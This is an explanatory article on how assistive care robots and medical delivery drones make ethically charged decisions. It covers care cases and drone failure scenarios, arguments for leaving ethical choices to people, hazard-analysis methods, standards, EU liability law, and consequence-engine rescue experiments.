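# Ethical decisions by assistive robots and drones

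## What assistive robots and drones are, and the choices they face

An assistive robot helps a person with daily life, care or rehabilitation, by doing physical work, by talking and reminding, or both. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and civilian operators use drones for delivery, rescue, medical and humanitarian work. Both kinds of machine increasingly act without a person at the controls, and some of their actions affect whether people are hurt, helped or overruled. Machine ethics studies how such machines should choose. Its questions differ from the more familiar ones about whether anyone should build or buy the machines. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) distinguish the ethics *of* robots, which guides the people who make and use them, from ethics *for* robots, which supplies the principles a robot should follow when nobody is supervising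 it.

### Who decides what

Brian Marquis, who is 59 and lives in Durham, New Hampshire, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda, who looks after him, uses a motorised wheelchair. Several times a day, a wheeled robot the couple call Robbie rolls into their living room, asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video if he says yes. It also reminds him about meals, water and medicine. Robbie is a Stretch 4, which sells for nearly $30,000 (O'Brien, 2026, *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*).

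Robbie makes few decisions itself. It uses its own cameras and sensors around the home to work out where it is and who is in the room, and it gives washing prompts only after Brian has gone into the bathroom. Otherwise it follows a care protocol that people programmed beforehand and that hangs on the couple's wall. But Brenda now leaves Brian with the robot when she goes out for groceries or a mahjong game, so a refusal or an accident can happen when no other person is home.

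In care homes, staff usually make more of the decisions. During a three-month study in a British home, Pepper, a child-sized robot built for conversation, worked for about an hour a day, mostly with one resident at a time. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that success depended on how easily staff could tailor Pepper's activities and routines, and that unreliability and lack of time were obstacles.

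Drones leave more decisions to the machine. Since August 2026 the American company Zipline has flown prescriptions to homes around Beachwood, Ohio, for the Cleveland Clinic, with four aircraft making about 20 deliveries a week, according to *Zipline*, a running profile of the company on the trade site DroneXL. The aircraft weighs 55 pounds (25 kg) empty, hovers at about 300 feet and lowers the package in a pod on a tether. Zipline told DroneXL in written answers that its software runs more than 500 safety checks a second. If a check finds a problem, the aircraft chooses the course it calculates to be safest, such as flying back to its dock or firing its parachute. The pod looks for a suitable place to set down and returns if it finds none. Zipline's staff monitor every flight but have no joystick or live video.

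Other operators give a remote pilot a few commands. *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted to the delivery firm UPS Flight Forward, describes a four-rotor drone called the Matternet M2. It flies a fixed route while a pilot in Kentucky monitors flights in Florida, Ohio or North Carolina. The pilot can tell it to hold, reverse course, resume or make an emergency landing. The drone makes the decisions for which a distant pilot would be too late or out of contact. Its fault system determines when to fire the parachute, and if the control link stays down for a set time, the drone heads for the nearest of several landing zones that planners picked in advance.

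Observers can easily misjudge how much a machine does on its own. When a robot brought someone a drink at a University of New Hampshire demonstration in April 2026, an engineer was operating it. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a paper on robots that help people manage their medication, points out that an earlier robot that gave people with dementia help as they needed it also relied on a human operator.

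### How common the machines are

Medical drones have a longer record than care robots. Rwanda's government has used Zipline to deliver emergency blood since 2016, according to Tanis's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026). In London, drones carry blood samples between Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals, and DroneXL's *Apian Drones Flew 13,000 NHS Items. One Render Shows the Blood Route* (2026) reports that the network now includes Great Ormond Street. Regulation has moved more slowly in the United States, where most commercial operators need an individual waiver under a 2016 rule to fly a drone beyond the sight of its pilot or a chain of observers, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Beyond Line of Sight*. In July 2026, the FAA submitted for government review a final rule meant to make such flights routine, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for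 review* (2026).

Care robots in 2026 mostly talk to people, give reminders and entertain. Li, Chen and Yu (2026) watched robots recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess with residents at a nursing home in Shenzhen (*How large is China's companion robot market?*). Unsupervised use at home is newer. *Co-STAR* (2026) was a one-week trial of a robot that gave mental exercises to people with dementia. It describes itself as the only study, among those it compares, in which a robot autonomously ran repeated sessions in the homes of people with dementia.

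Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) report in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that about 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024 and that forecasters expect around 82,000 in 2026. Most working robots are still single-purpose factory machines, though general-purpose AI models have begun to control more versatile ones. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day, and in a hospital one of those mistakes could kill someone.

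### Four cases

Four situations bring out what is hard about these choices.

Suppose a care robot brings an older woman her evening tablets and she says she doesn't want them. The robot can accept her answer, explain what the tablets are for, ask again in an hour, or alert a nurse or a relative. The right choice depends largely on whether she has made up her mind or has forgotten what the tablets do, and on whether missing a dose is trivial or dangerous. The robot may not know these things. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked people in elder care about a milder case, in which a resident declines a therapy session. All the groups agreed that the resident should have the final say, but all except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. They may not agree about medicine, because skipping a heart drug is usually more serious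 than skipping therapy.

In the two-person rescue, two people are walking towards a hole in the floor that neither has noticed, and a robot has time to get in front of only one of them. Roboticists have staged this in the laboratory, with small robots in place of the people. Should the robot go to the nearer person, the frailer one or the child? Hutler and colleagues compare robots with search-and-rescue dogs, which no one expects to judge whose life comes first. A trainer might teach a dog a rule, such as going to children before adults, but the judgement would be the trainer's. In 2023 Hutler and colleagues doubted that robots had a better sense than dogs of what matters morally in a scene. AI models have improved a great deal since, and people disagree about how far that changes the answer.

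In the failing drone case, a drone carrying blood loses a motor over a town and has perhaps twenty seconds of controlled flight left. It can reach a road with moving cars, a park where a few people are walking, or the roof of a building that may be empty. Real incidents have come close to this. In July 2026, a Zipline aircraft came down by parachute over a neighbourhood in Greenville, Texas, and drifted onto a street about three feet from a parked pickup. In September, another landed in the southbound lanes of a highway in Cypress, near Houston. Nobody was hurt either time. DroneXL asked Zipline how it decides where an aircraft under a parachute comes down over a road or a yard, but had not received an answer by late November.

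The nurse robot example comes from Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. A patient asks the robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby is showing signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's own robot is too far away to help. The nurse robot refuses the request and goes to the patient in distress. Slavkovik and colleagues add that the thirsty patient should have no override here, meaning no power to make the robot carry out an order it has refused. Few people would disagree with any of this, so the case is a useful minimum test, which a method fails if it sends the robot for the water. Recognising a cardiac arrest and knowing how sure to be before ignoring someone are still difficult.

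### Why stopping is not always safe

Engineers have long designed machines to stop when the right action is unclear. This works when the machine has a safe state, which is a condition, such as standing still, that it can enter at any time without harming anyone. Robbie has a safe state for most of its day, since it can halt in the hallway and wait for someone to come.

*Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a study of robots in senior living communities, cites a nursing robot called RIBA that can lift a person in its arms. If such a robot lost power while moving a patient from bed to wheelchair, it might drop them, and if it froze, the patient would be stuck in mid-air until help came. A two-legged humanoid has to keep balancing to stay upright, and O'Brien notes that one that trips and falls endangers people with limited mobility. A drone in flight has no safe state, because hovering drains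 the battery and a parachute slows the fall but gives up most of the control over where the drone lands.

Medical ethics traditionally treats causing harm as worse than allowing it. Hutler and colleagues argue that a robot can cause harm, not merely allow it, by failing to finish a task it has taken on. If a surgical robot fails to remove a sponge from an incision, for example, they argue that it has caused the infection that follows.

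A robot's inaction can matter even when the robot did not cause the danger. In the two-person rescue, a robot that stays still lets both people fall, and in the nurse robot's ward, it lets a patient die. Philosophers disagree about whether letting harm happen is as bad as causing it, but either way, a designer who makes "do nothing" the default has chosen an outcome for these people. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids both causing harm and allowing it, and Hutler and colleagues object that the law blurs a distinction doctors rely on.

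### Harm, risk, wellbeing and autonomy

A harm is a setback to someone's wellbeing. *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones* (Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe, 2020) divides human welfare into physical health, psychological welfare and material welfare, such as money saved. Hutler and colleagues list more kinds of harm, including injuries to dignity and reputation, but they exclude mere inconveniences. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe has caused an inconvenience, whereas a shop-cleaning robot that knocks away an old person's walking frame may cause a serious injury. The same physical effect can also count differently depending on context, since a surgeon's incision is part of the treatment but a nicked artery is not.

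Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is a much greater risk than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise.

"Autonomy" has two meanings here. A person's autonomy is the ability to make their own decisions and act on them, which is roughly how the elder-care groups understood it. A machine's autonomy, as Hutler and colleagues define it, is the ability to carry out tasks and reach goals to some degree in new surroundings without complete outside control. They contrast it with automation, in which a machine repeats a fixed task in a stable setting. More of one kind can mean less of the other. A robot that could decide, unsupervised, to keep pressing a patient to take her tablets would have more autonomy than Robbie, and the patient might have less.

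### Ethical machines and ethical theories

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds by their relation to ethics. An ethical impact agent affects people for good or ill, whether or not anyone intended it. A drone that gets blood to a hospital sooner is an example. An implicit ethical agent has built-in safeguards against bad outcomes, such as the Matternet M2's automatic parachute. An explicit ethical agent uses a representation of right and wrong to choose between actions while it runs. The nurse robot would be one if it compared its duties to the two patients and acted on the result. A full ethical agent can do this and also has consciousness, intentions and free will. The standard example is an adult human. The current debate about assistive machines is mostly over whether to stop at implicit safeguards or add explicit ethical reasoning.

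Anyone who adds it needs some idea of what the machine should represent, and moral philosophy offers several. In consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best outcome for everyone it affects. In the two-person rescue, a consequentialist robot would estimate each person's chances and go where its help would do the most good. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, people have duties to one another that hold even when breaking them would produce a better overall outcome. In many versions, it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and a patient's refusal still counts even when ignoring it would do her some good.

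Someone using virtue ethics starts from character and asks what an honest, brave or kind person would do. The approach has no formula and relies on judgement that comes with practice. Care ethics starts from relationships and the needs of people who depend on others. Someone using it would ask why the woman refused her tablets and what had happened between her and the people who look after her.

Designers and ethicists have developed six main views from these ideas and from ordinary safety engineering. The first leaves ethical choices to people and keeps the machines simple. In the second, a robot predicts what each available action would do and takes the least harmful one. The third gives the robot ranked rules that logic can check, and the fourth has it weigh duties learned from ethicists' judgements. The fifth is based on care and character. The sixth and newest has a general-purpose AI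 model judge actions using a written list of principles. The views differ on three points: what a machine should do when a person refuses help or gives a dangerous order, how much risk it may impose on others to help someone, and whether anyone can write down the right values in advance.

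## The case for leaving ethical choices to people

The first of the six views is that people should make the ethical choices and engineers should build machines that seldom face any. The best-known argument for it comes from van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about right and wrong without human input at the time and considers more than safety. In James Moor's terms, they would stop at implicit safeguards. They examined machine ethicists' reasons for going further, found none good enough, and concluded that the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to build artificial moral agents.

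### The argument

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins begin by distinguishing between working in a morally charged place and having to make moral decisions. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech. Lives depend on it, but it only advises the human operator, who decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will enter hospitals and homes, but deny that the robots must therefore make moral decisions.

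On safety, engineers have long dealt with dangerous machines by adding protective features or limiting where people use them. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. Some machine ethicists reply that robots are becoming too complex for designers to foresee what they will do. The answer is again to restrict the setting. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not predict its next move, but this endangered no one because it could only play Go.

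Some choices remain after both steps, such as whether to keep pressing the woman who doesn't want her tablets. For these, the view relies on a claim about what robots cannot do. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey (2017) reviewed robots that researchers had described as ethical and found that they worked only in narrow situations. A cash machine that pays out the right amount isn't obviously making an ethical decision, since there is only one correct answer. Moral competence matters when a situation is ambiguous and someone has to work out what the people in it mean and need. Sharkey saw no robot that came close to this competence, and thought the responsible course was to keep robots out of roles that require it, including some in the care of children and older people.

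This premise is more dated than the others. In 2017 robots could not reliably understand ordinary language, and Sharkey counted that among the obstacles. General-purpose AI models can now discuss a person's refusal to take medicine at length and suggest possible reasons for it. It is unclear whether they judge well enough for a robot to act on their answers, but the gap in understanding is less obvious than it was.

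Better software would not remove another of Sharkey's reasons for doubt. The philosopher Patricia Churchland argues that human morality grew out of the way mammals feel pain and care for their young, and robots do neither. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, is the most detailed reply to the case for leaving ethical choices to people. It argues that emotions may be essential to good decisions in humans but not to good decisions in general.

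Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whose argument Simpson (2024) restates in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argued that using an autonomous weapon would be wrong even if its moral decisions were as good as a human's, because it could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. They compared the weapon to a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racism. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he never broke a rule. Purves and his colleagues allowed that the objection might be outweighed if a machine made far fewer mistakes.

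Simpson thinks the argument is unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies more specifically that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either, so a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason may be better than troops who will only probably act for a right one.

The worry extends beyond weapons. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots in general will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need in moral decisions. This seems to matter little in a rescue. If a robot keeps someone from falling into a hole, that person is safe whatever the robot's motives, and few people would prefer a worse rescuer with better motives. Motives matter more when a robot comforts a lonely person, because that person also wants somebody to care.

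Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise two more objections to robots that would supposedly reason better about ethics than we do. Nobody could confirm that the robots reasoned better without an agreed standard of moral truth, and people who hand over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer the first objection with the example of a driver who has a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child. The driver can only react by instinct, but a computer might have time to take the moral considerations into account, and we can think that an improvement without a theory of moral truth. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of skill more seriously, especially in care work, but they see it as a reason to limit which decisions people hand over. They think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions so that we can keep making worse ones ourselves.

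Part of the dispute is about words. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe it cares about them. They would call such machines safe robots, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that are supposed to have ethical reasoning skills. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists, wrote a joint reply. They count machines designed to avoid unethical consequences as part of their field, so they may describe a safe robot as implicitly ethical.

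In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues defend calling some robots ethical rather than just safe. If you stop a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement, you keep her safe, but you also do good because you foresaw the harm and acted to prevent it. A robot that does the same has no intentions, but it carries out those of its designers. This is a fair reason to credit the designers, though it doesn't tell us whether a robot should choose between two children. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings and far from practical use.

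### Finding the hard choices in advance

To keep robots from making ethical choices, designers have to identify those choices before the robots face them. Sometimes designers can remove the choices, which Robbins calls envelopment in later work that Formosa and Ryan describe. A dishwasher cleans plates inside a closed box, so it doesn't have to avoid hitting people the way a humanoid robot at a sink would. Designers have enveloped an AI system when they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Zipline's delivery method has a similar advantage because only the pod comes down near people.

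A home robot has to move among people and talk to them, so its designers can't isolate it from them and need a way to search for hazards. Safety engineers in other industries use HAZOP ("hazard and operability"), in which a group takes each function of a system and asks what would happen if it deviated from the plan. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to ethical hazards in assistive robots.

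In an EHAZOP session, the group first lists the robot's functions, such as reminding someone to take medicine, and its characteristics, including its physical design and how much it does on its own. The facilitator then introduces seven guide words: *more*, *less*, *early*, *late*, *opposite*, *in addition* and *never*. Each describes a way the robot might differ from what its user expects. The group forms "what if" questions by applying a guide word to one function, to several together, or to a function combined with a characteristic.

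For a medicine reminder, *late* might lead someone to ask what happens if the robot reminds the woman an hour later than she expected. She may have come to rely on it and missed a dose. *More* combined with autonomy might suggest that the robot tells her daughter about a refusal when the woman thought the conversation was private. The participants describe a scenario, name the hazard in it and record both. Not every guide word fits every function, and Menon and colleagues recommend letting people move freely between guide words because one hazard often leads to another.

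They tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The participants were the paper's five authors, three in the house and two online. They gave Ari three functions: reminding a user to take medicine, offering a video call when the user looked lonely, and suggesting stretches after the user had sat still for a long time. They had time to analyse only the last two functions and parts of the robot's physical design.

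The group recorded 21 hazards, although several kinds, such as loss of privacy and deception, appeared more than once. Two were not in the British standard they used for comparison. In one, Ari wrongly infers how a user feels, and the user begins to doubt their own feelings. In the other, repeated prompts lead a person to start associating socialising with curing a bad mood.

For the video-call function, most participants thought that they could have found the first four hazards under *more* without EHAZOP, but probably not the other three. This evidence is modest, since Menon and colleagues acknowledge that using themselves as participants may have introduced bias, and no second group tried to find hazards without the guide words. No patients, relatives or care staff took part, although the method is largely meant to involve them. Still, the two new hazards are specific enough to be useful.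 A designer who has read about the first might make Ari ask how someone feels instead of telling them that they seem lonely.

### What the standards ask of a designer

Standards bodies have turned parts of this approach into requirements and guidance. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, was published in 2014. A designer following it identifies the robot's hazards, assesses the risks and reduces them, first through design, then through protective measures, and finally through instructions and warnings. The designer must also keep wrong decisions the robot makes on its own from creating an unacceptable risk of harm, which can mean limiting what the robot may decide.

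ISO registered a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still a final draft in June 2026. It covers service robots in commercial as well as personal use, and bases its requirements partly on the conditions in which robots and people touch. It is not intended for industrial or medical robots, so some hospital machines would come under other standards.

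The British standard, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), gives guidance on identifying ethical hazards and reducing the risks from them throughout a robot's life. It replaced BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) and was revised to help users identify ethical risks better. An ethical hazard can be psychological or social as well as physical, so a reminder that leaves a woman doubting her own memory could count as one even if the robot never touches her. The guidance is for managers and operators as well as designers, which makes sense, because a care home can create a new hazard by using a robot for something its designer never planned.

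A designer can follow both standards and still have to decide whom a robot should help first. The standards help designers notice this decision and record how they dealt with it.

### Who answers for the harm

People also want to keep moral choices in human hands so that someone can be held responsible for mistakes. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine acts in ways its makers could not predict, there may be nobody it is fair to blame. He called this a "responsibility gap". Robert Sparrow made the argument famous in 2007 by applying it to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon kills a civilian, the programmers did not choose the target, the commander did not control the choice, and punishing the machine seems to make no sense. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

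The same could happen in a care home. A robot might learn from one resident's habits that "no" often means "ask me again", and then pester another resident into taking a double dose of medicine. Its manufacturer, the home and the nurse on duty could each say they had not chosen this behaviour.

Sharkey, by contrast, argues that people remain responsible for what a robot does. Drawing on the philosopher Deborah Johnson, Sharkey compares a robot with a landmine, which explodes far from the people who made and laid it. Those people are still responsible, and would be even if the mine could somehow decide when to explode. On this account there is no responsibility gap, but people may be tempted to pretend there is one, and talk of "ethical" robots strengthens that temptation. People who want to leave choices to humans sometimes use both arguments, but the two are hard to reconcile, because if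 humans always remain responsible for what a machine does, the objection to letting it choose cannot be that there is no one to blame.

Keeping a person in charge can also produce a different injustice. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the operator's taking the blame protects the technology. Brenda Marquis could end up in this position if Robbie sent an alert to her phone during a mahjong game and she missed it. People might say she had been responsible for Brian at the time, though she could have done little from across town.

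Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, tries to close the responsibility gap by arguing that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to work out who is to blame when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question and think it matters more whether the machines redistribute risk fairly. Their reply also applies well to medical drones, which may spare patients a dangerous wait but put people under the flight path at some risk.

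Formosa and Ryan treat the gap as a practical problem that people can solve by agreeing beforehand who will be responsible for what. A dog's owner is responsible for what it does without controlling everything it does. For driverless cars, they cite a proposal to make all users pay a tax or insurance premium that covers the harm the cars cause. They concede that this may leave a "retribution gap", because some people want to see an individual punished and an insurance fund can't satisfy them.

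These replies work less well for the operator Elish describes. An organisation that names a human overseer in its paperwork makes clear whom to blame, but it may have chosen the wrong person. Blaming the overseer is fair only if they had the information, time and power to change what happened. Otherwise, the blame belongs with whoever decided how the machine would act and how many people would watch it.

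### What European law requires

Three EU laws bear on oversight and liability for assistive robots, and most of the relevant provisions are only now coming into force.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar procedure. AI that performs a safety function in a machine or medical device can count as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The Act originally set August 2027 as the date its rules would start to apply to AI in such products, but EU institutions have moved to postpone that to August 2028.

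The Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It sets requirements for mobile machines that work without constant operator involvement. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely and to stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. ISO's draft standard for service robots relates to both the directive and the regulation, so manufacturers will probably consult it when showing that their robots comply. Separate aviation rules cover aircraft.

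The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product whether or not anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, and the harm can include medically recognised damage to someone's psychological health. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove a defect, a court may presume one, provided that a defect is likely. This fills much of the financial side of the responsibility gap, since a victim can win compensation without finding somebody to blame. But the product must still be defective, and a drone that had to choose between two bad landing places might not count as defective.

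The oversight rules fit Robbie well, because someone can stop it in the hallway without making things worse. They fit less well when a machine has no safe state to enter when someone stops it.

### When nobody can answer in time

The example of the woman who doesn't want her tablets supports leaving ethical choices to people. Unless the dose is urgent, the robot can accept her answer, tell a nurse and wait. As long as a nurse comes, the robot doesn't have to judge whether the woman is competent to refuse.

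The nurse robot can also pass its test without ethical reasoning. Its designers need only give it a rule that a suspected cardiac arrest takes priority over any errand. The rule works because they could foresee the conflict and because almost everyone agrees about the answer. Detecting the cardiac arrest is a difficult medical and technical problem, but it doesn't require ethical reasoning.

The failing drone is a harder case because, in the seconds before it lost control, a remote pilot would have to notice the alarm, understand where the aircraft is, compare possible landing places and send a command. Little public data exists on how often human supervisors of robots and drones can be reached or how quickly they respond, which is a serious weakness in a view that relies on them. Zipline and UPS Flight Forward do not appear to rely on a quick human response, since their aircraft can fire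 their own parachutes.

Formosa and Ryan base their reply on cases like this. They agree that a toaster needs no ethics, even though it can burn someone. But they think safety is not enough in three kinds of situation: when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. If a machine faces one of these situations and cannot sensibly pass the decision to a human, perhaps because there is no time, they think it should be able to make a moral judgement. Better engineering would make such situations rarer, but some would still occur.

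Defenders of human choice can reply that the drone still doesn't need to judge anything. Its designers can decide beforehand that an empty roof is better than a road, and a road better than a crowd, and the drone then follows their instructions. This is as much an ethical decision as one made in the air, but people made it, with time to think and to ask those who live under the route. Sharkey similarly argues that programmers effectively determined what the robots that researchers call ethical would do. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises happiness. They call the car a simple moral agent, but one could equally say that its manufacturer decided that the number of pedestrians is what matters.

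Both sides accept that someone must decide in advance how a machine will act when no one can be consulted, but they disagree about how much to leave open. Regulators and neighbours can read a fixed default and object to it before anyone is hurt. However, the people who write it don't know the particular circumstances in which it will apply.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves give a good example of that weakness. A woman who has had a few drinks tries to drive away from a violent partner, but a breathalyser in her car stops it from starting. They use the story to show how hard it is to say what a machine ought to do. Formosa and Ryan use the story against them, since the car has no ethical reasoning and only applies a rule written for ordinary circumstances. They ask whether this is better than a machine that could try to take her situation into account. The answer depends on how often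 the machine would get it right, because letting drunk drivers persuade the car to start would also kill people.

It is sometimes right not to use a machine where it might face such choices. A hospital that can't say what its robot would do if the power failed in the middle of a lift shouldn't let it lift patients. But keeping machines away can also harm people. Formosa and Ryan note that confining driverless cars to closed zones would leave everyone else exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. A hospital that gives up its blood drone because of what might happen under the flight path has to consider the patient who must then wait for blood to arrive by van.

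Leaving ethical choices to people works well for many care robots, which can either follow a decent default or call someone who will answer. It works less well for a drone over a town or a robot holding a patient. Even to set a fixed default, designers need to know what each option would probably do to the people nearby, and sometimes only the machine can gather that information.

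## Predicting what will happen and choosing the least harm

In the second of the six views, the machine itself uses that information to find the least harmful action, much as a consequentialist would. The best-known example is in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), in which Winfield, Blum and Liu at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave a small wheeled robot a consequence engine. This simulator predicts how each action would affect the people and machines nearby.

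### How the engine works

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which could drive the robot without it. At the start of each cycle, a tracking system locates everyone and detects which way they are moving. The engine then simulates each possible next action in turn, along with everyone else's movements, and scores the danger to each party. After all the actions have been scored, a rule called the safety/ethical logic compares the scores and passes the result to the controller, which acts on it.

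Each cycle took half a second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events per cycle. That was enough to test about 30 actions, each for 10 simulated seconds. The robot could travel at most a metre in 10 seconds, but the arena was only 2.2 metres long.

The robot relied on a simulator running on a laptop connected by wifi, motion-capture cameras for tracking, and the position of every hazard, which the researchers had programmed in advance.

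### Why the robot drives into someone

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot and a person who are both approaching a hole. The robot has four possible moves. Outcomes are scored 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a probably fatal fall.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
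| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the rule picks an action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it picks the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here, turning right scores 4 and the other three actions score 10, so the robot turns right and runs into her. A robot that only avoided collisions would have stood still and let her fall.

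Suppose the person has brittle bones, and the designer raises her score for the collision from 4 to 10. She is now in equal danger whatever the robot does, so the robot protects itself by either turning left or standing still. If the designer had chosen 9, the robot would still have hit her.

The example also leaves out probability, although a real person might notice the hole and avoid it. If the engine multiplied each score by the chance of the harm, a 30% chance of a fall would score 3, less than the 4 for a certain collision, so the robot should keep out of her way. With these scores, running into someone makes sense only if they are more than 40% likely to fall, so a robot shouldn't do it unless it can estimate that chance reasonably well.

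### The trials

In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person. This proxy swerved to avoid obstacles, but it could not sense the hole, a virtual square 60 cm across, and drove straight towards it. The ethical robot was heading for its own destination. When its engine predicted that the proxy would fall, it left its route, got close enough to make the proxy swerve away from the hole, and then continued. It rescued the proxy in every run.

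Winfield and colleagues then added a second proxy, so the robot faced the two-person rescue. Winfield reports in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that the robot rescued one proxy in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

The robot had time to save at least one proxy. In videos of the failures, it sets off towards one proxy, detects the other, turns towards that one and reaches neither in time, which Winfield calls dithering. The successes depended on luck, because the proxies never started at exactly the same place or moment. Sometimes the engine detected one proxy's danger first, and the robot was already on its way when it detected the other's.

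The dithering occurs partly because the engine replaces its predictions every half-second, using current positions. This corrects errors before they grow, but it also means the engine keeps no record that a rescue is under way.

### Choosing whom to save

Engineers could fix most of the dithering with a commitment rule, which would keep a robot heading towards the person it had set off for unless switching would be clearly better. The laboratory's next ethical robot had a rule of this kind, acting on its best option only if that option beat the next best by a set margin.

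A robot that commits to going to one person still needs a way to choose which person. If it goes to whoever it detects first, it will favour people its sensors pick up easily. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a tie-breaking rule but decided against it because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds.

However, leaving out the rule doesn't make the robot neutral. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a five-by-five grid to check the engine's decisions by logic. One of the two simulated people never fell into the hole but the other sometimes did, although nobody had decided that the first person mattered more. The robot always began by moving to the same far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal. Whenever both people then headed for the hole together,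 the hole lay between the robot and the second person. A robot in a hospital ward could similarly favour the beds on one side without anyone intending it.

Several tie-breaking rules are reasonable. Tossing a coin gives both people an equal chance, and going to the nearer person makes a rescue more likely to succeed. Going to the child first assumes that a child's life has priority, which many people believe and others reject. Any of these rules would have been better than dithering, which saved nobody in 14 runs.

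More recently, *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposed that a robot use the priorities of the people involved to decide whom to help first. In one example, a robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for help finding the pharmacy. Each user has rated in an app, from 1 to 5, how much priority different groups should get. The robot judges each person's claim by the other's ratings. Bob gives people with small children a 5 and elderly people a 4, so by his own ratings Alice goes first. If the robot finds no agreement, it uses a default such as first come, first served.

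In simulation, the robot answered within 1.5 seconds. The approach seems well suited to errands in a care home, where residents could discuss the ratings beforehand. It is less suited to rescues, because a stranger walking towards a hole won't have filled in a profile.

### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. One Nao had the engine and another played the human. The engine ran about once a second and compared at most five options: going to either of two marked locations, or to one of three points on the human's predicted path. It inferred where the human was going from where the human was looking.

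Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's three laws as rules. The first covers harm to humans. The second requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Vanderelst and Winfield chose these laws to demonstrate the method because they are explicitly about how robots should treat people, but did not argue that they were the right laws.

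The engine turned the laws into a score for each option. It rated the human's safety from 0 to 1 by how far they would end up from the dangerous location. If the rating was 0.75 or lower, it became the option's whole score. With the paper's settings, this happened when the human would end up within about 36 cm of the danger. If the rating was higher, the score combined the robot's own safety with a bonus for obeying an order or a penalty for ignoring one.

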